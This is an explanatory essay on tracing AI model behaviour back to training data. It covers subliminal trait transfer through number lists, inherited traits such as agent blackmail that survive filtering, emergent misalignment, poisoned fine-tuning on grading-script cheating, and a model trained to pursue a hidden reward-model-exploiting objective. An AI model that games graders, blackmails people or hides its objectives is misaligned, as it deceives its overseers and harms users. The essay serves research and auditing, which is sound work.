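A difference that persists over many runs can still have an indirect cause. Sindlinger and colleagues retrained their small models without the sentences that supported certain facts, then gave them multiple-choice questions. Removing these sentences had much less effect than removing those that showed a grammatical pattern, and on some questions the retrained model did better. With the Warsaw sentences gone, for instance, Warsaw was no longer a likely wrong answer for other countries, so a model that had missed the capital of the Czech Republic could now choose Prague, even though the deleted sentences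 didn't mention it.

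## Unwanted behaviors that no training example displays

The career advice that made OLMo misaligned was visibly bad, so an auditor who read a few examples might have suspected them. But a model can also pick up a preference or a harmful tendency from data that contains no instance of it and gives an auditor no such hint.

Most of the known cases involve distillation, which means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs. Developers use it to pass on a strong model's abilities. Suppose the company deleted every reply about household chemicals from a teacher's replies and trained its chatbot on the rest, yet the chatbot still recommended mixing bleach and vinegar, as the teacher did. A search for the most similar documents would still return ten, perhaps recipes that use vinegar, but none would explain the answer.

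### Owls in lists of numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an extreme case they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Code and step-by-step reasoning can carry traits in the same way.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, repeated the experiment with open models such as Qwen2.5-7B. Their teacher was the ordinary model with a line like "You love cats" in its instructions. They asked it to continue number sequences and filtered out any reply that referred to the trait. They then fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of the model without that line, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. Finally, they asked the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and counted how often it named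 the animal in the teacher's instructions.

The transfer works mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights. Chauhan and Shah studied this condition in small networks in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*. A student trained only on random noise can acquire its teacher's ability to classify handwritten digits if both networks started with the same weights.

Chauhan and Shah note that earlier work proved such transfer is guaranteed when the teacher's learning rate is small enough. The main idea takes only a few lines. Let δ be the small change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait. On an input x, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about J(x)δ, where J(x) is a table of the rates at which each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to shrink half the squared difference, its weights move by Δ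 = ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)δ. The dot product of this move with the teacher's change is

$$\delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J(x)\,\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Since a square can't be negative, imitating the teacher on any input never moves the student against the teacher's change. If the teacher got its trait from one small training step, δ points in the direction that lowers the loss on the trait, so the student's step will usually lower that loss too.

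Suppose a teacher model and a student model each have two weights that start at 0, and each model's output is the sum of each weight times the matching input. The question that reveals the trait has the input (2, 1). One training step on this question moves the teacher's weights to (0.2, 0.1), which raises its output on the question to 0.5. The student is trained only to match the teacher's output of −0.1 on a different input, (−1, 1). With a step size of 0.5, one step moves the student's weights to (0.05, −0.05). Its output on the question that reveals the trait rises from 0 to 0.05, a tenth of the teacher's.

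The cosine similarity between that training input and the question is about −0.32. A nearest-example explanation would rank it below an input that had nothing in common with the question, even though the student learned from nothing else.

The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because the models then differ by more than a small change. It also covers only one small step, while real fine-tuning takes many, so experiments are needed to measure how much of a trait a language model picks up.

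### One direction, thousands of small pushes

Blank and colleagues trace most of the effect to a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's behavior when added to its embeddings. To calculate the teacher's vector, they ran the original model with the line about cats and with a neutral instruction, then averaged the difference between the embeddings. For the student's vector, they averaged the difference between the embeddings of the fine-tuned student and the original model, both run with the neutral instruction. The two vectors became closely aligned during training, but for a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1.

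Blank and colleagues also removed the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers, leaving the line about cats in place, and the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they added the vector to a model that had no such line, a student trained on its numbers did acquire the preference. Resetting the finished student's embeddings to their original values along the student's vector removed more than half of the trait. A single direction therefore accounts for much of the effect but, as they acknowledge, not all of it.

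The vector also helps predict which traits will transfer. The researchers tried 16 animals on Qwen. Adding the matching vector never made raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs the favorite, and none of these four preferences passed to a student through numbers either.

Many training examples can be responsible for a single direction inside the model. The gradients on the teacher's numbers had a small but consistent component along the vector. Suppose each list pushes the student 0.05 units toward cats, and also pushes it randomly by about 1 unit either way, which is 20 times as large. Over 10,000 lists, the consistent pushes add up to 500 units, while the random ones mostly cancel and leave about 100. Deleting the ten lists with the strongest consistent push might remove one or two of the 500 units.

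Whether the student picks up the teacher's preference depends heavily on how the developer trains it. In the language models that Blank and colleagues tested, the preference transferred only with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights, not when they updated all the weights. Transfer also required an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. With plain gradient descent, a few weights with huge gradients drowned out the signal. Other researchers have reported success with plain gradient descent after tuning the settings, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result. Subliminal learning may therefore be less common in practice than the owl experiment suggests, and an auditor who suspects it should ask how the developer fine-tuned the model.

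Other researchers have studied which tokens carry the signal. Zur and colleagues proposed that some numbers are entangled with animal names, so that making the number more probable also makes the name more probable. According to Blank and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues then found that the transfer persisted even without the entangled tokens. They traced the signal to a sparse set of "divergence tokens", which occur where teachers with different biases would predict different next tokens. For example, if a cat-loving teacher would continue a list with 713 and an owl-loving one with 402, the token at that position carries information about the teacher's favorite animal.

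As with the bad medical advice in TAME, a small share of the tokens can still be spread across many documents. If each of 10,000 lists had two divergence tokens, the signal would appear in every list. A reader could see that "perfectly safe" was a suspicious phrase in the medical advice, but nobody can tell by reading a list that 713 is a suspicious number. Finding the divergence tokens requires knowing what differently biased teachers would have written.

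### Random numbers with no teacher

The numbers don't have to come from a model with the trait. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, fine-tuned models on about 20,000 prompts whose replies were random numbers between 0 and 999. For each number in each reply, they estimated how far training on it would push the model toward naming a particular animal as its favorite. They then trained a fresh copy on the same replies but masked some of the numbers so the model didn't learn to predict them. Masking the numbers that pushed against elephants, for example, could change a model's favorite from lions to elephants.

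Influence estimates succeeded here in picking out useful tokens that had no visible connection to the behavior. But the most effective numbers differed between models, and even between random seeds and data orders for the same model. An auditor therefore couldn't list the numbers that promote a preference for elephants and search other training sets for them. Because the numbers were random, the preference came from how they interacted with a particular model during a particular training run, not from anything hidden in the data.

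Long and Paulo call their results preliminary and don't know why the method works. A favorite animal is also a weak preference that may be unusually easy to change. Their experiment doesn't show that someone could produce dangerous advice in the same way.

### Traits that survive filtering

Companies usually distill models on replies to ordinary requests rather than on number lists, and the student can inherit the teacher's faults along with its abilities. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) calls these inherited faults hereditary traits. It cites experiments in which Conmy transferred negative emotion, blackmail by AI agents and political censorship from one model to another. Filtering out the documents that obviously displayed the trait did not reliably prevent the transfer.

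An earlier study of the same problem, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, found that what replaces the suspect data matters. (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, or training on sample replies.) The traits included blackmail and confusion about the current date. Dropping certain small sets of prompts didn't remove these traits, but keeping the prompts and having a different teacher answer them did.

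One hypothesis in the study is that the student infers from its training data what sort of assistant it should be. If the replies all fit an assistant that would also resort to blackmail, the student may adopt the whole character, including behavior that no reply displays. In another version of the hypothesis, the model has already learned a particular assistant's character in pretraining, and fine-tuning only determines which character it adopts.

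A calculation with invented numbers shows why replacing data could work where deleting it fails. Suppose a student model starts with equal odds of being a ruthless assistant or a decent one. Of its 20,000 training replies, 800 are each 1.01 times as likely to come from the ruthless assistant as from the decent one, and the other 19,200 are each 1.001 times as likely. If the student updates its odds by Bayes' rule, it multiplies these ratios together.

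| Change to the data | Resulting odds |
|---|---|
| Delete the 800 most revealing replies | More than 200 million to 1 for the ruthless assistant |
| Replace them with replies 1.03 times as likely from the decent assistant | About 86 to 1 for the decent assistant |

In this example, most of the evidence is in the ordinary replies, although none of them would look suspicious. The auditor could fix the behavior by replacing the 800 replies but would be wrong to conclude that those replies had caused it. Goodfire's experiment with switched replies had the same limitation.

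Nobody has shown that language models combine evidence this neatly, but the hypothesis fits a case in which filtering the training data did not stop a model from saying "your feelings are valid". *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* reports that fewer than 0.2 percent of the training documents contained both the word "valid" and the word "feeling" or "concern". The filters removed 10 percent of the documents, at least fifty times the number that contained those words.

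Some traits that a student model picks up from its teacher can cross between model families, so shared starting weights can't be the whole explanation. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, November 2026) used a teacher that had been trained to favor gambles and that sometimes rationalized breaking a rule to take one. The teacher was a version of Qwen, but the habit of rationalizing also passed to a Gemma model and a Llama-based one.

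The students could acquire the habit even from dilemmas in which both the gamble and the safe option were allowed. Since no answer could break a rule, a filter for violations would have found nothing to remove. But this data was easier to interpret than a list of numbers, because the students also trained on the teacher's reasoning, and a careful reader might have noticed that it leaned toward gambling.

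How well an auditor can trace a trait therefore depends partly on how obvious it is in the data. Rosser and colleagues write that simple methods, such as asking a language model to judge each document, can work well when the behavior is obvious from the text. The task becomes much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset. The filtering study supports the first point, because a language-model judge was the best way to find data that causes emergent misalignment after the researchers mixed it into harmless data.

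To study the harder case, Rosser and colleagues used datasets written by teachers with a deliberately planted trait and datasets written by clean teachers. Their method, GradDiff, identified the planted trait without being told what to look for. This is useful progress because other methods, such as Concept Influence, normally need someone to choose a trait before they can score documents. But an auditor of an ordinary chatbot will seldom have a clean version of the training data for comparison. Identifying the trait also doesn't show which documents transmitted it or how many the company would have to replace.

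### Villains on the web

Even documents that seem to fit the behavior perfectly may not be its cause. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origins of emergent misalignment in web text. They fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 27 billion weights, on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Afterward, 17 to 35 percent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject of the advice.

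The researchers used sparse autoencoders to compare these models with copies fine-tuned on good advice, and picked out features that the harmful advice had strengthened. Many related to sarcasm, manipulation or requests that a chatbot drop its restrictions. They then strengthened selected features one at a time in the well-behaved models, and about a fifth caused misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62 percent of the answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning on bad advice. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the selected ones can control the behavior.

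For the attribution, Vetter and colleagues then ran a million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated each harmful feature. The top documents included stories about villains, descriptions of coercive control and first-person accounts of abuse. For features related to sarcasm, the documents covered many subjects and had only a mocking tone in common.

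An auditor would find this list very persuasive, because a model whose outputs express a desire to rule the world has a feature for megalomaniacs that responds to web pages about them. To test whether such pages could produce the behavior, Vetter and colleagues took the top documents for three of the features, wrote a matching user request for each, and fine-tuned models on the pairs. In one version, they only cleaned up the formatting and kept the human author's content and tone. In another, GPT-4o mini wrote a new question and answer inspired by each document. They also made synthetic pairs from random documents.

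The table shows the share of misaligned answers for the two Gemma models, each trained on 1,000 pairs at the highest learning rate tested.

| Fine-tuning data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked documents in their authors' words | 2.29% | 4.58% |
| Synthetic pairs based on top-ranked documents | 6.25% | 10.42% |
| Synthetic pairs based on random documents | 3.75% | 3.96% |

The human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but synthetic pairs on the same themes did. Subject matter also mattered, since synthetic pairs based on villains and domination caused more misalignment than those based on random pages. Pairs made from one Gemma model's documents also caused misalignment in the other, which suggests that the cause was something in the text rather than the kind of model-specific signal that transmits a love of owls through numbers.

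Incoherent answers make the comparison in the table less clear than it looks. Fine-tuning on the human-written documents made 73 percent of Gemma 2's answers and 32 percent of Gemma 3's incoherent, and Vetter and colleagues did not count these as misaligned. Among Gemma 2's coherent answers, the misalignment rate was about 8.6 percent with human-written documents and 7.5 percent with synthetic pairs. For Gemma 3, the rate was still higher with synthetic pairs, at about 11.5 percent compared with 6.7 percent. The difference may therefore be partly because web pages make poor chatbot replies, and training on them damages the model before it can learn anything else from them. At lower learning rates the models stayed more coherent, but the human-written documents caused little misalignment.

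The result doesn't rule out the villain stories as a cause either. Fine-tuning a finished chatbot on a story is very different from including the story in pretraining, when the model is still learning what a villain is. Vetter and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates the harmful persona and that synthetic question-and-answer pairs attach it to the assistant role. If so, the stories could be an essential cause whose effect fine-tuning can't reproduce. Settling this would require pretraining with and without such documents, which the researchers couldn't afford.

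They also had to use a public collection of web pages in place of the models' pretraining data, which is secret. The list therefore shows what kind of document activates the feature, but not whether any listed document taught the feature to the model or was even in the training data.

### Harmless apart, harmful together

Sometimes an unwanted behavior comes from a combination of training examples. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. When they gave the model the same instruction after fine-tuning, about 7 percent of its answers were misaligned, roughly as many as before. When they diluted the cheating examples to 20 percent of the data with clean examples that had an ordinary instruction,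 the rate rose to 16 percent, but only when the grading-script instruction was present.

They explain that the model can't learn from the cheating examples alone whether to associate the bad behavior with the task or the instruction, since the two always appear together. A simple regression shows the effect. The task has strength 3, the instruction has strength 1, and the model uses the smallest weights that produce a bad behavior score of 1 when both are present. These weights are 0.3 for the task and 0.1 for the instruction, so the instruction without the task gives a score of only 0.1. Adding clean examples, in which the task appears without the instruction and the score should be 0, lowers the task's weight to 0 and raises the instruction's weight to 1. The instruction alone then gives the full score of 1.

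In this case, removing the clean examples would weaken the bad behavior. An auditor who looked for documents resembling that behavior would find the cheating examples, test them alone, and see almost no effect. Clarke and colleagues warn that auditing or filtering training data in isolation can miss such problems, though they have demonstrated the effect only in small models and on purpose-built datasets.

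In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The company said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause the sycophancy.

If every one of those changes was necessary, undoing any one of them would have fixed the problem, so a leave-one-out test would have attributed the entire effect to each. The opposite happens with forty copies of a forum post, where the test attributes no effect to any single copy.

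## When a top-k list misleads an auditor

In the bleach case, the company sent the auditor ten documents and a note calling them "the source". The auditor might conclude that the chatbot copied its answer from one of them, that whoever wrote them is to blame, or that deleting them will stop the chatbot from giving that answer. If all ten look harmless, the auditor might conclude that the training data is clean. A top-k list can be good evidence of copying, but it is much weaker evidence about who is to blame or whether deletion will work, and almost no evidence that a dataset is clean.

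### Copying

To show copying, an auditor needs a close match and a reason to think the model saw the original, so a list ranked by similarity is the right kind to ask for. If a listed document shares fifty consecutive tokens with the answer, anyone can check the match by reading the two texts, and its presence in the training data shows that the model had access to it.

The list covers only the data the company searched, though. Li and colleagues describe a high rank as evidence of support "within the candidate corpus", and they intend their tool to help human reviewers, not to assign legal or causal responsibility automatically. Suppose the company searched its fine-tuning data, but the chatbot had learned the phrase from a cleaning blog during pretraining. The list would show the closest fine-tuning reply, and the auditor couldn't tell from it that a closer match existed elsewhere. Even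 a perfect match may not identify the author, since the forum post could be quoting a magazine column.

Looser resemblance is harder to interpret. Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo (2024), in *Exploring Musical Roots*, search a music generator's training data for recordings that resemble its output. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), a review of attribution in music generation, describes work in which such similarity rankings largely agreed with human listeners' judgments. That agreement is a useful check on the search, but it confirms only that the recordings sound alike, and two songs can sound alike because they use the same four chords as many other songs.

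James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that attribution would reliably separate copying from coincidence if it worked. But he thinks the research on attribution decay gives reason to expect that attribution will fail for the models people care about, and that courts will need other ways to assess copying.

### Blame

An auditor who blames a source for an output claims that the output would have been different without it. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, tested how often resemblance justifies that claim. They matched each generated picture to the closest training image, then used their diffusion ensembles to regenerate the picture without that image or, for art, without anything by the same artist. They counted the attribution as false if the new picture still matched what they had removed, after correcting for chance.

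Dai and Gifford trained one image generator on 1,336 artworks and another on 50,000. The first produced a picture whose closest match was *Man in Prayer*, which may be by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and the picture changed a great deal without Campin's work. The second produced a picture closest to Thomas Jones's *View of Castel Gandolfo*, but that picture stayed largely the same without any of Jones's work. They also trained two series of 62 generators on small images, and in both series false attributions rose almost steadily with the size of the training set.

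An auditor who saw the generated landscape beside Jones's painting would probably find the resemblance convincing. The test shows that Jones's files weren't necessary to generate the picture. It leaves open whether the files of a larger group, such as all 18th-century landscape painters, were necessary, and Dai and Gifford say their main findings don't rule out attribution to larger groups.

A list ranked by estimated influence doesn't rely on resemblance, but the same outliers may top it whatever the query. *ARIA* (2026) also describes this failure in music generators. The auditor can test for it by asking the company for the ten top-ranked documents for an unrelated answer, such as a pancake recipe. If most of the same documents come back, the list gives no particular reason to blame them for the advice about bleach.

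A company could also run several methods and send the auditor whichever list pointed to an outside supplier. Schoenegger and Roth found that methods using different kinds of information agreed little, and that this held across model families and sizes. Methods may agree better when comparing the importance of two documents than when ranking the whole dataset, so an auditor who suspects a specific document could ask for a direct comparison with another.

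Payments may depend on these judgments. *Computational Copyright* (2023) proposes paying royalties for training music that causally influenced a generated track. But a company that successfully argued that an output was unattributable could still be liable for how it trained its model, as The Art Newspaper (2026) points out.

### Repair

The ten documents may be good leads. A short list can suggest what kind of data to remove even when removing only the listed examples would not be nearly enough, as in Goodfire's study of OLMo 2.

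A method's test results can make the list look more useful for repair than it is. Dai and Gifford note that researchers typically evaluate attribution methods by omitting "large swathes of influential data" instead of single examples. The company could truthfully say that its method passed a removal test, even though the test removed thousands of documents and the auditor's list contains only ten.

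Dai and Gifford suspect that attribution decays because training data encodes important features redundantly. If so, removing duplicates before training might make outputs easier to attribute. That possibility gives a company a reason to merge copies before ranking documents. A top-ten list that gives forty reposts a single entry has room for nine other documents, which makes it more informative than a list of ten reposts.

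### When nothing on the list looks bad

If a top-k list looks clean, the data may be clean, the ranking may have missed the harmful documents, or the harmful documents may not look harmful. The number-list experiments showed that a model can acquire a trait from data in which no reader would notice anything wrong.

*LoRIF* describes a training example that an auditor with only similarity lists would have missed. The researchers searched the training data of OLMo 3 7B for examples that two gradient methods independently ranked first for many queries but that a similarity search did not retrieve. One of these contained a request for discriminatory content presented as fiction. The assistant reasoned about safety, added a disclaimer and then complied.

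The researchers went looking for such a case, so this one case doesn't show how often similarity searches miss harmful examples. The example may also be one of the outliers that rank at the top of many gradient-based lists. Still, a reviewer would want to know that it was in the data.

People can also miss a problem when the list contains evidence of it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with image classifiers that they had deliberately made unreliable. They added a spurious signal, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, to the training photos of one class. The signal appeared with the label in the training data but had no real connection to it. They counted a model as defective if adding the signal to other photos made it predict that class more than 85 percent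 of the time.

Two hundred people then rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, and others also saw an explanation, such as training images ranked by influence or scores for how much the model relied on chosen concepts. The table gives the median ratings.

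| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Training images ranked by influence | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Participants who saw the ranked training images gave the same median rating whether the model was sound or defective, and a warning made no difference. Without a warning, the images lowered the median from 4 to 3 for both kinds of model. The images seem to have made people more cautious in general without helping them identify the defective model. Only participants with both a warning and the concept scores rejected the defective model.

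The rankings did contain useful evidence. When Adebayo and colleagues started with a test image that had the spurious signal, more of the top-ranked training images also had it if the model was defective than if it wasn't. But to discover that a model relies on hospital tags in X-rays, for instance, an auditor would have to choose an X-ray with a tag and then notice that the top-ranked training images all have tags. An auditor who didn't already suspect the tag would have no reason to choose that X-ray.

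A version of Hanawa and colleagues' same-label test could even have led a user to think that a defective model had learned the class properly. For defective models, a larger share of the top-ranked training images came from the test image's class, but those images matched the test image because they had the same tag.

These results come from image classifiers and rely on a coarse five-point scale. The influence scores came from a simpler model trained to imitate the original network. People reading text may notice different things. Some evidence also supports example lists as explanations. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2021 user study in which heat maps of the important parts of an image were no more effective than nearest training examples.

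*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal an unknown spurious signal after all. It compares explanations from models that rely on the signal with those from models that don't. An auditor may be able to make a similar comparison if the company kept an earlier version of the chatbot that didn't give the bad answer. Without that version, the auditor is in much the same position as the participants who received no warning.

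### Four teams and a hidden objective

A professional auditor would normally do more than read a fixed list. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The model exploited supposed flaws in reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong.

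Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and they discovered the objective using a mix of behavioral tests, sparse autoencoders and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed.

The training data helped because the researchers had planted documents that openly described the supposed flaws. Once a team had a suspicion, it could search for related text and find an explanation in plain English. A trait transmitted through random-looking numbers would have left no such explanation to find. The experiment also can't show how much the data contributed by itself, because the restricted group had only one team and the other three teams had both weights and data.

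These teams could follow up on a suspicion with a new search, which the participants in the dog-breed study could not do. An auditor who finds an odd phrase in a top-10 list should therefore ask to search the data for it. If the company refuses, the auditor could at least choose several related questions and request lists for those.

### A second complaint

Suppose the company receives another complaint. Its chatbot has told a user to keep charging a phone with a swollen battery as long as the phone stays cool. The company fine-tuned the chatbot on 60,000 documents, and it sends the auditor the ten estimated to have influenced the answer most. All ten are posts from a phone-repair forum, and several contain careless advice about batteries, so the auditor is ready to blame the forum.

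Each of the ten posts adds 0.01 to the answer's log-probability, for a total of 0.10. But the positive scores across the whole dataset total 2.50, so the ten posts account for only 4 percent of the positive influence. The auditor asks the company to add up the scores by source.

| Source | Documents | Positive influence | Negative influence | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone-repair forum | 2,000 | +0.25 | −0.20 | +0.05 |
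| Electronics shop's support chats | 12,000 | +1.65 | −0.15 | +1.50 |
| Everything else | 46,000 | +0.60 | −0.50 | +0.10 |

The forum's net influence is smaller than that of its ten listed posts, because many of its other posts warn readers not to charge a swollen battery. The support chats contribute thirty times as much as the forum. Few mention batteries, but in most chats an agent assures a customer that a humming charger, a hot laptop or a flickering screen is normal. The chats are missing from the list because a chat's net influence averages only 0.000125, one-eightieth of a listed post's.

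These sums are still estimates, so the company checks them with a removal test. It fine-tunes the chatbot five times under each of six conditions and asks each version 1,000 questions about damaged batteries. As controls, it removes equal numbers of random documents of similar length from the other sources.

| Documents removed | Dangerous answers |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Ten listed posts | 29% |
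| All 2,000 forum posts | 29% |
| Random 2,000 from other sources | 30% |
| All 12,000 support chats | 9% |
| Random 12,000 from other sources | 26% |

If the standard deviation between runs is 2 percentage points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Removing the forum posts therefore made no detectable difference. Removing the support chats lowered the rate by 21 points, but removing the same number of random documents lowered it by 4, perhaps because the chatbot had less fine-tuning overall. The best estimate of the chats' own effect is therefore 17 points.

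The forum could still be a cause that matters only when the chats are absent. To check, the company could remove both sources and see whether the rate falls well below 9 percent. It would also have to decide what to do about the chats, which may have taught the chatbot to be polite to worried customers. Replacing the false reassurances with better replies might preserve that politeness, but the company would need to test the new version too.

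### What to send with the list

The auditor could have avoided blaming the forum if the company had sent a few more results with the original ten posts.

| Result | What it would show in the battery case | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive influence on the list | 4 percent | Scores for the whole dataset or a random sample |
| Strongest negative influences | Forum posts that warn against charging | None, once the scores exist |
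| Sums by source | +1.50 from the chats, +0.05 from the forum | A record of each document's source |
| Lists from other training runs | Whether the same ten posts return | One training run and one round of scoring per list |
| Removal test with a random control | A 17-point effect from the chats | 30 training runs |

Scoring a fine-tuning set is practical for many companies. At the speed Kowal and colleagues reported for influence functions, scoring 60,000 examples would take about 19 hours, not counting the time to prepare the inverse Hessian. For pretraining data, a company may have to estimate the total from a random sample. It should then state how much of the data it sampled, because a few highly influential documents outside the sample could change the result.

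Even when the company scores every document, random error can make the list's share of positive influence look too small. Suppose 46,000 documents have no influence, but each score has a random error of typically 0.0001. About half the errors are positive, and together these would add about 1.8 to the total positive influence. The auditor could mistake this noise for diffuse influence. Net sums by source are much safer because independent errors mostly cancel. For the same 46,000 documents, the typical error in their sum would be only about 0.02.

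The company also has to state how it ordered the list. Schoenegger and Roth point out that there are several valid ways to rank gradient scores, such as putting the most helpful documents first or ranking by absolute size, which mixes positive and negative influences. In the battery case, a list by absolute size might include a strong warning from the forum, and a reader who didn't know the sign of its score could count it as another bad post.

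Checking whether the list is stable requires retraining the model, but a company can start with two checks that take less compute. It can run a second attribution method on the same model, preferably one that uses a different kind of information, and it can compare the list with lists for unrelated answers. Neither check replaces retraining, since two methods can agree on a list that would change if the model were retrained with a new random seed. Even a list that stays the same across seeds may not identify documents with a real effect, as the tests on handwritten digits showed.

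The removal test takes the most compute, but the sums by source can reduce the number of runs it needs. Once the sums pointed to the support chats, the company could have compared two runs without the chats to two runs without 12,000 random documents. With the same variation between runs, the standard error would have been 2 points, still small compared with the 17-point difference. This would have taken four runs instead of thirty, though it would not have ruled out the forum as a cause.

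For a behavior learned in pretraining, even four runs may cost too much. The company could run the test on a smaller model and present the result as evidence about that model only, because the most influential examples often differ between models. If it can't afford any removal test, it should describe the list as leads. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* similarly calls the passages Steerling retrieves a proxy for influence "rather than a faithful or causal account". Calling ten documents "the source", as the note did, is a much stronger claim.

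### Auditing from outside

An auditor without the weights or the training data can't calculate any of these sums, but can still test some explanations, most simply by asking the chatbot about other things. If it recommends charging swollen batteries but gives sensible advice about humming chargers and flickering screens, a source about batteries is more plausible. If it reassures the user about everything, the auditor should doubt an explanation based only on ten posts about batteries. The test can't identify the support chats as the source, but it can show that the company's list leaves most of the behavior unexplained.

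Some services reveal the probability a model gives to each token, which an outsider can use to test whether the model trained on a particular document. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) combines such evidence from separate chunks of a document into a judgment about the whole document. To detect fine-tuning data, it also compares the chatbot with the original model before fine-tuning. Suppose a forum post's average log-probability per token rises from −3.2 in the original model to −1.1 in the chatbot, while similar posts written after training rise only to −2.9. Then the chatbot probably trained on that post or a close copy.

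That would contradict a company that denied using the forum, but it wouldn't show that the post influenced the advice. The chatbot also trained on 46,000 documents that had little to do with batteries, and many of them might pass the same test.

These tests depend on memorization, so they don't suit some kinds of training. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) considers a company that promises not to train on its customers' private documents. If the company breaks its promise by using them in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for replies that score well, the documents may affect the chatbot only indirectly, through the preferences of the model that scores the replies, and the chatbot might never learn their wording. The paper therefore repurposes data poisoning, which can tie a lasting behavior to a trigger. An outsider can look for that behavior in the finished chatbot without controlling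 the training, but has to plan ahead, so the method can't help with a complaint that has already arrived.

Asking the chatbot where its answer came from is easy but unreliable. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested whether a language model could tell if a passage in its prompt had affected its answer. The model credited the passage 98 percent of the time when it had been influential and 65 percent of the time when it had not. After special training, versions of the model wrongly credited 21 to 38 percent of the passages that had no influence and correctly credited 86 to 92 percent of those that did. Identifying the influence of a document used in training months earlier would presumably be harder, because that document is not in the prompt.

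Records are more useful when a system looks up material as it writes. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* describes music systems that log which recordings they used for each generation. If the chatbot searches a help database before it answers, the auditor can ask for the log and see which pages it retrieved. The log wouldn't cover what the model learned in training, so an outsider who suspects that the forum or the support chats influenced the model still needs the company's cooperation. It may be most useful to ask the company to run a removal test, with the auditor choosing which documents to remove and which questions to ask afterward.
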